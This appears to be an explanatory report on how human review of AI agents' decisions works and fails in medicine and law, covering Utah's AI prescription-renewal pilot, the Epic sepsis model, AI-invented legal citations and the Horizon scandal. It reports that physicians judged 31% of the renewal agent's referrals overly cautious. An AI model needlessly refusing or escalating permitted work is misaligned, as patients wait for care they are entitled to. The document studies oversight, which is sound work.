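| 20% | 20 errors | 11 errors | 8 errors |

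Reviewing more decisions can make each review worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and that they may eventually lose the skills needed to judge the output. If a clinic doubles the share of decisions it reviews from 5% to 10% with the same staff, its reviewers might catch only 30% of the errors in those decisions, down from 60%. The clinic would then still find, on average, about one of every 33 errors the agent makes.

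### Choosing which decisions to review

Most clinics would rather have reviewers check the renewals most likely to be wrong. Suppose a rule marks 100 of the day's 1,000 renewals as risky, perhaps because the patient takes many drugs or the interaction check returned a warning. If the clinic uses all 50 daily reviews on this group, reviewers see half of it. They then find an error that occurs only in the risky group after about three occurrences instead of 33.

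Risk-based sampling finds the kinds of errors that people already suspected, because someone has to choose the signs of risk that put a decision in the group for review. Errors outside that group never come to light. The lisinopril renewal would probably fall outside it, because the medication list showed one drug, the dose was unchanged and there was no warning. Spironolactone was missing from the list, which made the renewal dangerous and also made it look safe.

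The usual answer is to keep reviewing some decisions at random. If the clinic reviews 40 renewals from the risky group and a random ten of the other 900, it finds a repeated error after about four occurrences in the risky group and about 150 elsewhere. Detection is slow among the low-risk renewals, but the random reviews also let the clinic estimate how often those renewals go wrong.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar choice for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. If the AI caught every error of the kinds it could detect, 21 jurisdictions reached the target when staff reviewed only the cases it flagged, and 27 did when staff also carried out ordinary reviews. If it caught only 60% of those errors, the numbers fell to 17 and 25, so the combined approach also depended less on the AI's quality.

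Agents with nearly equal accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

### Why an agent's errors are harder to sample

A tired pharmacist may overlook one drug interaction and catch the next, but the renewal agent makes the same mistake for every patient whose other prescriptions are missing from the clinic's list. One advantage of this consistency is that once the clinic finds a single case, it can search its records for all the similar ones, provided it logged the right fields.

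But the reviewers' mistakes can repeat too. If they work from the same incomplete list as the agent, they would miss this fault even if they reviewed every renewal. An average catch rate can hide this. Suppose reviewers catch none of the errors from certain faults, which cause a fifth of all errors, and 75% of the rest. Their average catch rate is 60%, so the clinic might expect to find any fault after about 33 errors, but reviewers would never find some faults. A clinic can measure the catch rate for each kind of fault by planting known errors among the cases it sends for review, including renewals where the dangerous drug appears only in the pharmacy's records.

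Updates can also make earlier reviews a poor guide to the current agent. Afolabi and colleagues list changes in performance after model updates among the safety concerns for medical AI. If the vendor replaces the model after the clinic has collected 3,000 clean reviews over 60 days, the clinic needs another 60 days at 50 reviews a day to establish as much about the new agent. If the vendor updates the model every month, the clinic never gets beyond about 1,500 reviews of one version. Even if they are all clean, the clinic can't rule out an error rate of 0.2%, or 0.33% once it allows for the errors its reviewers miss. A reworded instruction or a new interaction database can have the same effect as a new model.

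After each change to the agent, a clinic can review a large share of the agent's decisions, then reduce that share as more reviews find no errors. Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals uses similar review quotas. The clinic can also run stored past cases through the new version and send reviewers the ones where the decision changed. Some of those changes will be random variation, and the stored cases can reveal a new fault only if they include the kind of patient it affects.

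## Why is review afterwards not enough in medicine?

Reviewing an agent's decisions afterwards can stop it from repeating an error, but the review may come too late for the patients already affected. This is a serious limit in medicine for several reasons:

- Some injuries are permanent.
- One fault can reach many patients before a reviewer finds it.
- Many errors never come to light, because the harm looks like the patient's disease.
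- A reviewer usually sees only what the agent retrieved, which may not include the fact that mattered.

### Permanent harm and hidden harm

Suppose the patient in the lisinopril case dies because the high potassium stops her heart. If the clinic discovers a week later that its medication list omitted spironolactone, it can correct the list and protect other patients, but it can do nothing for her.

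The clinic may also never learn that its agent contributed to her death. Doctors often prescribe both drugs for heart failure, and people with heart failure sometimes die suddenly. Her doctor could reasonably write "heart failure" on the death certificate without suspecting the prescription. A blood test after death would not help, because potassium rises in everyone as dying cells release it.

Statistics can miss such deaths and injuries too. At the 2.2% rate of high potassium in the lisinopril trials, 10,000 patients with hypertension would have about 220 cases even without the agent. Chance alone would move that count up or down by 15 or more about a third of the time, so ten extra cases caused by an agent would not stand out.

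Human doctors have caused this kind of harm on a large scale. In 1999 a major trial showed that spironolactone prolongs life in severe heart failure, and doctors in Ontario began prescribing it much more often to patients who already took lisinopril or a similar drug. David Juurlink and colleagues reported in 2004 that hospital admissions for high potassium among these patients rose from 2.4 per 1,000 in 1994 to 11 per 1,000 in 2001. They estimated 73 extra hospital deaths in 2001. A reviewer reading one chart might have found nothing wrong, since the prescription followed good evidence. In part of Scotland, a similar rise in prescribing brought no rise in admissions, probably because doctors monitored patients' blood more closely.

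### How Utah's renewal pilot works

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let an AI agent legally take part in renewing prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The company Doctronic runs the agent under an agreement that temporarily sets aside some state rules. The agent can renew about 190 medicines, including lisinopril and spironolactone. It can't prescribe controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose.

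The procedure is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft". The patient proves her identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The agent looks up her prescription through Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests she should have had. It then either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.

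### How many renewals physicians review

The agreement reduces human review in three phases. The last column of the table gives 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the error rate when reviewers find no errors, assuming they miss none.

| Phase | What physicians review | When | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every renewal for the first 250 patients | Before the order goes out | 1.2% |
| 2 | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards | 0.3% |
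| 3 | 5–10% of renewals | Monthly, afterwards | Depends on the volume |

Published accounts differ on what the figure of 250 refers to. The signed agreement counts patients across all medicines, but Fortune (2026) reported at launch that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the rule changed. Each group of medicines now moves to the second phase separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move.

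The new rule provides much better evidence about each kind of drug. The agreement sorts its medicines into at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs and mental health drugs. If the first 250 patients had been spread evenly over nine classes, each class would have had about 28, and 28 reviews without an error only rule out an error rate above about 10%. With 250 reviews in each class and no errors, the rate that can be ruled out falls to anything above 1.2%.

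If reviewers caught only a quarter of the errors, as Kobewka and colleagues estimated for preventable hospital deaths, the bounds for the first two phases would rise to 4.8% and 1.2%.

Reviewers would be slow to find a fault in the third phase. By September 2026 the agent had completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, or at most about 67 a month. At that pace, a 10% sample would cover about seven renewals a month, and reviewers would need almost four years to collect the 300 reviews without an error that would rule out an error rate above 1%. More patients would make the sample larger, but would also expose more people to each fault. At 1,000 renewals a day, with one in 100 wrong, the agent would send 300 wrong orders in the month before reviewers opened the first file, and a patient given a 30-day supply at the start of that month could have taken all of it by then.

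The second phase also leaves a gap, because the agreement sets no deadline for the physicians' later review. State officials have said only that it must happen soon after the agent issues the prescription.

### What the 91% and 97% figures measure

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The agent had recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Two figures, 91% and 97%, then circulated for how often physicians agreed with the recommended renewals.

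The 91% and 97% figures are both correct but measure different things. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the first physician agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information in the other 9%. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives laboratory results as an example of that information. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommendations. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a favourable commentary, cites only the 97%.

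The higher figure comes from a lenient rule under which a recommendation fails only if both physicians object. No second physician reviewed the recommendations that the first had approved. Suppose second physicians would have objected to 9% of all the recommendations, as the first ones did. Since both objected to 3%, at least one would have objected to 15% (9 + 9 − 3), and both would have approved only 85%. The 91% is therefore the better estimate of how often a single physician would have approved the renewal.

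All the physicians worked with Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. A State of Utah presentation to the medical board added that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as with each other. This comparison is sensible, but reviewers who rely on the same incomplete record as the agent can make the same mistakes.

Doctronic has also advertised 99.2% agreement with human clinicians. According to the company's proposal, that figure compares treatment plans from 500 urgent-care consultations, so it doesn't measure agreement on renewals. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that company scientists wrote the study and that nobody had independently reviewed it.

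Physicians considered 69% of the agent's referrals to them appropriate and 31% overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This would help patients who had to wait unnecessarily, but the reviews collected so far would then be weaker evidence of the agent's safety. The state office said it was in no hurry to make the agent less cautious.

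### The figures to September and who checked them

In October 2026 the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER published data that Doctronic had reported to the state. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises the data. From January through September, patients made 2,317 refill requests, and the agent completed fewer than 600 of them (at most 26%).

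This is far below the 72% in the May results. The two figures probably have different denominators, since many requests may have ended before the agent made a recommendation. For example, a patient might fail the identity check, ask for a medicine that isn't on the list or give up halfway. An evaluator would want to know how many requests ended at each step, because a patient who gives up may go without the drug.

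The data also included 13 renewals with safety concerns in which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the agent, or about 2% if reviewers examined 600 renewals. The 3/n bound applies only when reviewers find no errors, so neither the 1.2% nor the 0.3% would fairly describe the agent's overall record.

The state relied on ten volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor for an outside check. Doctronic has said there were no adverse events. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* noted that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. It added that the company had rated its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst.

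These reports are limited evidence of safety, because the agreement requires Doctronic to report only the adverse outcomes it learns about. A patient with high potassium would probably go to a hospital with no connection to the company. Pharmacists can see that an AI system generated the renewal, but the prescription carries a physician's name, so the hospital's doctors might have no reason to tell Doctronic or the state.

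### The objections and the state's replies

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the launch. It argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about dose, side effects and new interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without such a decision can remain on the wrong treatment for months or years.

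The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. It also pointed out that the board's role was advisory, and invited the board to review the data. This was a good answer for the first phase, but the board's objection is stronger in the later phases, when the order goes out before a physician sees it.

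Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported the suspension and warned that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until there was independent evidence that they were safe. It argued that agreement rates alone can't establish safety. An evaluation should also check whether the agent misses clinically significant problems, wrongly approves or denies refills, or treats some groups of patients worse than others.

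Since the launch, the state has started an independent evaluation, formed a working group with the board, and removed butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the list. But ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that Doctronic still planned to reduce human review and expected to move soon to fully automated refills. Under the agreement, the pilot ran until October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the state.

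### What the agent never retrieved

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic should have to get a patient's health record before renewing a drug. Surescripts mainly shows which drugs pharmacies dispensed. A health record may also contain laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, allergic reactions and notes from a recent hospital stay. It might show that a specialist had told the patient to stop a drug that still looks active in the pharmacy data.

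In the invented lisinopril case, Doctronic's agent might have done better than the clinic's agent, because the pharmacy data would probably have included the spironolactone the other clinic had prescribed. But it might not have found a potassium result. If the patient said her last blood test was fine, the trace would contain her statement but no result to check it against, so an auditor could not tell whether her potassium had been normal, high or never measured.

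The rules that tell the agent when to call a physician have the same limit. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, said that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Some information may not exist anywhere until someone examines the patient. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that pharmacists can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, but the agent can't.

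The state considered three options:

- Require Doctronic to retrieve the health record, or else give the patient a free telehealth appointment before renewing.
- Require Doctronic to recommend one of these, and record the reason if the patient declines.
- Leave the pilot as it was.

The office recommended the second. It argued that a strict requirement would shut out many patients without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. An auditor could also use the recorded reasons to distinguish a patient who had no earlier provider from one who refused access, but still wouldn't know what the missing record contained.

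Part of the office's argument is weaker. The office said the missing records would matter less because the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But lisinopril and spironolactone are both on the list, and patients who take them together need frequent potassium checks. The same memorandum proposed blood tests for patients taking chlorthalidone, another diuretic on the list. Its extra safeguards for riskier drugs did not mention spironolactone.

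The agreement requires Doctronic to log every decision point and make the log available for review. However, it relieves the agent of telehealth providers' usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. A patient who wanted to know why the agent renewed her drug might therefore depend on the company to explain it.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals can use a weak tool for years before an outsider measures how well it works. Early treatment can save a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large supplier of health-record software, sold a model that scored hospital patients' risk of sepsis and could alert staff. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it by June 2021, when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test covering 38,455 hospital stays.

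Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. At the alert threshold the researchers studied, the model missed 67% of these cases while raising alerts in 18% of all stays. It had a 63% chance of scoring a patient with sepsis above one without it, compared with 50% for random guessing and the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported.

A hospital that reviewed only the alerts could not have found the patients the model missed, because a missed patient produces no alert. If one of them died, the death would look like any other death from sepsis. To find these patients, the Michigan researchers had to identify every patient with sepsis from other data and then check what the model had done.

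Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital. In 2022 it released a revised version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. A 2024 Michigan study of the original model found that predictions made before clinicians began to suspect sepsis were no better than chance. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors were already worried, such as the tests they ordered. A review of its past alerts could therefore make it look useful even if doctors learned nothing new from them.

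### Coverage denials and appeals

In the United States, a patient whose health insurer refuses to pay for treatment can appeal, and a person then reviews the decision. The insurer learns of a mistake this way only if the patient appeals.

In a lawsuit filed in 2023, families of patients insured by UnitedHealth alleged that the company used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut short its payments for nursing-home care. The algorithm estimates how long a patient will need such care. According to the complaint, patients won more than 90% of their appeals, but only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let the breach-of-contract claims continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true. The judge also excused the plaintiffs from completing Medicare's appeals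 process first.

Broader figures suggest a similar problem, though they include denials made without an algorithm. The health policy organisation KFF found that private Medicare plans denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and the plans fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those appealed.

About 2.8 million denials therefore received no such review. The share of mistakes among them was probably lower than the 82% among appealed denials, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But even if only one in ten was wrong, about 280,000 patients were wrongly denied. Some may have been too ill to appeal, and others may have paid for the treatment themselves or gone without it. An insurer that counted only successful appeals would miss all of these patients.

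### The case for reviewing later

Reviewing every decision beforehand can also harm patients. A patient who runs out of medicine while waiting for a physician can have a heart attack or a stroke, and this harm is as hard to trace as harm from a bad renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. That figure covers every reason people stop taking medicine, including cost. The state's early report on the pilot also acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

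Physicians seldom reassess a prescription carefully before renewing it. In many practices, a covering doctor works through a queue of requests and may not look closely at recent test results. Hospitals and clinics rarely audit these approvals, so nobody knows how often two independent reviewers would agree with them. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's approval. Requiring the agent to be perfect would therefore hold it to a higher standard than current practice meets.

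This is a good reason to compare the agent with real doctors, which the state could do by having the same reviewers judge a sample of renewals from both without knowing which came from the agent. It is a weaker reason to rely on later review. The memorandum acknowledges that an emergency doctor can examine the patient and that a local pharmacist may know her history, while the agent has only her answers and the data it retrieves. A fault in the agent can also affect far more patients than one careless doctor treats.

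A review of a renewed prescription may also miss the harm from a skipped check-up. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that doctors use an expiring prescription to bring patients in for a check-up. If the agent correctly renews a blood-pressure drug and the patient skips that visit, the doctor may find a cancer later than they otherwise would, even though the renewal would pass an audit.

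How much to rely on later review should depend on the drug. In its answers to the public, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it is less willing to test an AI system where a wrong answer would cause more harm or be harder to undo. By that standard, a monthly sample may be enough for cetirizine, an allergy drug on Doctronic's list. It is much harder to justify for the blood thinner apixaban, also on the list, because wrongly renewing it can lead to a fatal bleed, wrongly refusing it can lead to a stroke, and a reviewer who reads the case a month later can't prevent either.

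## Why is review afterwards not enough in legal work?

Later review is not enough in legal work, even though legal errors may seem easier to reverse than medical harm such as a fatal bleed. Courts can set aside wrong judgments, but they limit how long people have to ask for a correction, and some harm remains even after a court has corrected the error. Many mistakes also never come before anyone who would look for them.

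### What a court cannot undo

Suppose an agent that manages a law firm's calendar omits the 30-day deadline for appealing a US federal civil judgment. A judge can forgive a late appeal if the client asks within 30 days after the deadline and has a good enough excuse. An audit 45 days after the judgment might therefore save the appeal, but by day 65 the client would almost certainly have lost the right to appeal, even if an audit fully explained the omission.

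Courts can be very strict about filing deadlines. In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), a prisoner challenging his murder conviction had 14 days to appeal, but the judge's order mistakenly gave him 17. He filed after the 14 days but within the 17, and the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that he was too late. A court would be unlikely to show more leniency to a client who relied on a wrong date from an AI agent.

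Once the time for an appeal has passed, the parties normally can't litigate the same claim again. A US federal judge can reopen a judgment because of a mistake, new evidence or the opponent's fraud, but a party has at most a year to ask on those grounds. The limit exists because people need to be able to rely on a judgment, but it means that an audit prompted by a client's complaint two years later will usually come too late to change the result.

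Disclosed confidences are even harder to repair. If an agent emails a client's lowest acceptable settlement to the other side, a court can order the other side to return the message and keep it out of evidence. That protects the privilege, but the other side still knows the amount. A court also cannot give back time that someone has spent in custody.

### Errors that nobody looks for

Anyone with access to a legal database can find out that a cited case does not exist, and an opponent has every reason to tell the judge. Other errors are less likely to be exposed. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that AI's legal mistakes range from fake cases to arguments that quietly hurt the client. An opponent who notices that the client's lawyer has missed the best argument will probably not mention it, and judges in adversarial systems mostly decide between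 the arguments the parties present.

Much legal work never reaches a judge. If an agent drafts a lease with a faulty clause on early termination, the tenant may discover the fault only when she tries to leave seven years later. A client who drops a good claim on an agent's advice may never learn that it was good. Only about 1% of US federal civil cases reach trial. Once a case settles, no judge rules on the parties' arguments, and the settlement can reflect a false precedent that neither side checked.

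### What the hallucination database counts

Charlotin's database contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal has found or implied that a party relied on material invented by AI, not if an opponent has merely alleged it. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, so the total is not a count of lawyers' mistakes.

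The database leaves out false citations that nobody noticed and any that a party withdrew before a judge discussed them. It also depends on which decisions the public can read. The AI vendor Vaquill reported that 1,492 (68%) of the 2,184 cases listed in October were American. Charlotin says his US coverage is stronger because court information is more accessible there, so that share doesn't show that Americans file more invented cases.

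Charlotin's quarterly case count for 2026 fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, but some of it may disappear as he adds older decisions. At least 33 of the 150 cases added between October 10 and late November were from earlier quarters, since the database then held only 117 from the fourth.

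No one knows how common invented citations are. Charlotin told Robert that he did not think there were "that many cases, all things considered". Sobel, Liu and Park searched millions of US legal filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid citations, according to the abstract of *A Typology of Typos* in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). They suggest this is partly because people are bad at citation too. Invented cases may therefore be rare compared with ordinary citation errors, or hard to tell apart from them.

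Other sources count cases differently. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) includes suspected and disputed incidents as well as confirmed ones. People without lawyers account for 64% of its entries, and lawyers or law-firm teams for 18%. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). It searched only published judgments, and many lower-court decisions are never published. None of these counts can provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI.

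### False citations by English prosecutors

In October 2026 the High Court decided *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, a challenge to the prosecution of a 14-year-old boy for an offence he allegedly committed at 11. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) gives the dates from the judgment. On April 21 a senior lawyer at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decided to continue the prosecution. Her written reasons referred three times to a 2024 decision called *R v J*. Her superior confirmed the decision to prosecute six days later.

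On October 7, the CPS disclosed those reasons to the boy's lawyers, who found that *R v J* did not exist. The false citation had gone unnoticed for five and a half months while the document stayed inside the CPS. Within eight days of the disclosure, the prosecutor had signed a statement admitting the error.

She said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that the principles she had cited were not in that case either, which would make the replacement a misgrounded citation. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error did not affect the outcome, because they had considered the disputed principles themselves and rejected the criticisms of them. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) points out that the court did not explain how the citation got into the record.

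The missing evidence was the prosecutor's search history. *The Guardian* reported that it understood an AI summary in an internet search had produced the case, while the CPS said publicly only that the error came from internet research. The court could still correct the legal reasoning by checking each principle itself, and it let the prosecution continue. If a principle had been wrong, the boy might have spent those months facing a charge that the CPS should have dropped.

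The CPS had already made a similar mistake in an extradition case. On June 3, 2025, it filed a document citing two nonexistent decisions, and a barrister copied the citations into a second document nine days later. The High Court had both documents when it gave two Romanians permission to appeal that September, but nobody noticed the error. The appellants' lawyers raised it on February 3, 2026, a week before the hearing and eight months after the first filing (Sweeting, 2026, *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania*).

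The internal review that followed was unreliable. In March the CPS wrongly told the court that its own barristers had not noticed the error first. Its junior barrister had been unable to find the cases and had alerted the CPS shortly before the other side raised the error. The prosecution dropped the two citations from its next written argument without telling the court that they were false. The CPS corrected its account only in June, after the judge had repeated it in a draft judgment.

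The CPS also reviewed 78 other cases the same lawyer had handled and found no similar problems. By the 3/n rule, that result at best rules out an error rate above about 4% in the lawyer's work. The review could establish only that AI was the likely source of the original problems.

The error came to light before the hearing, so it did not affect the judgment. But one of the Romanians, Andreea-Maria Tobosaru, faced a sentence of only four months, and the error had gone unnoticed for twice that long. If she had lost her appeal because of a false precedent and gone to prison in Romania, she could have served the whole sentence before anyone noticed the error.

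Courts can establish much more when the record survives. In *R v Gibson*, another English case from 2026, a police officer had used Microsoft Copilot to write a victim's statement for a sentencing hearing. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) quotes the officer's instructions, which asked for a statement that would achieve "the highest sentence", so nobody had to rely on the officer's memory of them. The record did not help the offender, however, since the Court of Appeal refused his application to challenge his 44-month sentence.

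### Orders withdrawn by two US federal judges

In June 2025 Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. About three weeks later, a lawyer for the company wrote to him that the opinion contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of several cases. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. By then, shareholders in a separate lawsuit had cited it to support their own case.

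In July Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named plaintiffs who were not in the case, misquoted the law and relied on statements from people who did not appear in the court record. The state's lawyers pointed out the errors within days. Wingate issued a corrected order that still blocked the law. He at first called the mistakes clerical and said no further explanation was necessary.

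Both judges gave explanations in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to them. Neals replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and against chambers policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both said the documents had gone out before the usual review.

The losing parties found these errors quickly because they knew the case files and had a strong reason to read closely, but they could not have discovered the cause from the orders. Neither judge's letter reproduced the prompts or the AI's answers, so an outsider still can't tell which errors came from the AI and which from the staff. Wingate also took the faulty order off the public docket and refused the state's request to restore it. A court can prevent reliance on a withdrawn order and keep the evidence by clearly marking the order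 as withdrawn instead of removing it.

Withdrawing an order corrects the official record, but lawyers and lower officials may already have acted on the order. A false statement of law in a judge's opinion can spread further than one in a brief, because other courts may treat it as authority.

### The Post Office's Horizon convictions

Horizon was accounting software, not an AI agent. The British Post Office introduced it around 2000 to record branch transactions and calculate how much cash each branch should hold. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, and the Post Office itself brought most of the prosecutions.

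Seema Misra ran a Post Office branch in Surrey. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and a judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison while she was pregnant. Her defence had argued that Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, might be at fault and had repeatedly asked for its data and error records. The judges who heard her applications let the trial go ahead without full disclosure.

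Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, kept detailed transaction data and a log of known errors. In many prosecutions the Post Office did not obtain the transaction data, and it did not disclose the error log to defendants. Sub-postmasters needed these records to show that a shortfall was false. The branch's own printouts came from the system in dispute, so they were not an independent check.

Sub-postmasters had reported unexplained shortfalls from the start. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that Fujitsu's expert witness, who had testified against Misra, had failed to disclose faults he knew about. The barrister also warned the Post Office about an instruction to shred the minutes of meetings on Horizon's problems. The convicted sub-postmasters did not receive his advice on the witness until late 2020, during their appeals.

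It took a civil lawsuit by more than 500 claimants to establish that Horizon was unreliable. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in the system could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. In April 2021, in *Hamilton v Post Office*, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. One was Misra's, ten and a half years after the jury convicted her. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024, because individual appeals would have taken too long.

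By June 2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion in compensation. The money could replace lost savings, but Misra had already served her time in prison and others had died before anyone cleared them. The first report of the public inquiry, published in July 2025, found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of the scandal.

An agent's operator could put an accused person in the same position. If a clinic used its log to blame a nurse for a wrong order, she would need the tool calls, the software version and any reports of similar faults to show that the agent had sent the order. The clinic and its vendor would hold all of this evidence.

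### The presumption that computers work properly

English law made Horizon's figures hard to challenge. From 1984 a party that relied on a computer record in a criminal case had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, the official body that recommends legal reforms, considered this rule impractical, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. Since April 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

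A defendant who produces such evidence can make the prosecution prove that the system was reliable. But the evidence usually consists of error logs and fault reports held by the other side, and a defendant who can't already point to a fault may struggle to persuade a judge to order their disclosure.

The presumption also misdescribes how software fails. Peter Ladkin, Bev Littlewood and colleagues argued in 2020 that large programs always contain errors, and that a system can work on most days and still produce a wrong figure on a particular one. Language models make the problem worse, because a model can run without any malfunction and still invent a case. Proof that an agent's server was running normally would be weak evidence that its output was correct.

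Barrister Paul Marshall and colleagues proposed that anyone relying on a computer record should first disclose the system's known faults and how its operator finds and records them. Defendants would then have this information before they had to identify a fault themselves. Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption that computers work correctly, but the consultation did not change the presumption. The ministry suggested excluding routine material, such as text messages and breath tests, from any reform, since a full inquiry into the software would rarely be worth the cost.

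### Proposed US Rule 707

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would require US courts to apply the standards for human experts to some machine output. According to National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025), the rule would cover output that a party offers without an expert, if the same statement from a witness would count as expert testimony. The party would have to show that the output was based on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the system had applied those methods reliably to the case. Output from simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

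Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes the example in the rule-makers' report, an AI diagnostic report used to show that a physician missed a diagnosis. By the same logic, an automated audit that concluded "the agent caused the error at step three" would probably have to meet the standard. A log entry such as "order sent at 10:42" probably would not, because it records an event and contains no opinion. A Horizon shortfall might also have fallen outside the rule as a mere accounting total, although its accuracy depended on complicated software.

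The rule is not in force. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department opposed. It took public comments until February 2026 and decided on May 7, 2026 not to advance the rule. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was then more than three years from taking effect. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported that the committee planned a small conference for the autumn to hear more views. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

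The American Bar Association opposed Rule 707, arguing that the existing rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis. Without a new rule, a party can still challenge an AI system's conclusion, but whether the party gets the underlying records will depend on the judge and on how well its lawyers know what to request.

### Can appeals, sanctions and insurance correct the errors later?

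Law can correct past errors through procedures that medicine lacks. A higher court can reverse a decision, a judge or regulator can punish a careless lawyer, and an insurer can compensate the client. Someone could reasonably argue that a legal agent needs little checking in advance, because these procedures already deal with human lawyers' mistakes.

The cases with false citations partly support this argument. In *LYC* the judges checked the prosecutor's legal principles without relying on the invented case, and in the extradition appeals the error came out before the hearing. The two American judges corrected their orders soon after the losing side complained. In each case, however, the error was visible in a document that an opponent with lawyers had received, and someone without a lawyer may miss even a visible error. The Horizon defendants could see the figure against them but not the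 evidence that it was wrong, and it took many years for appeals to help them.

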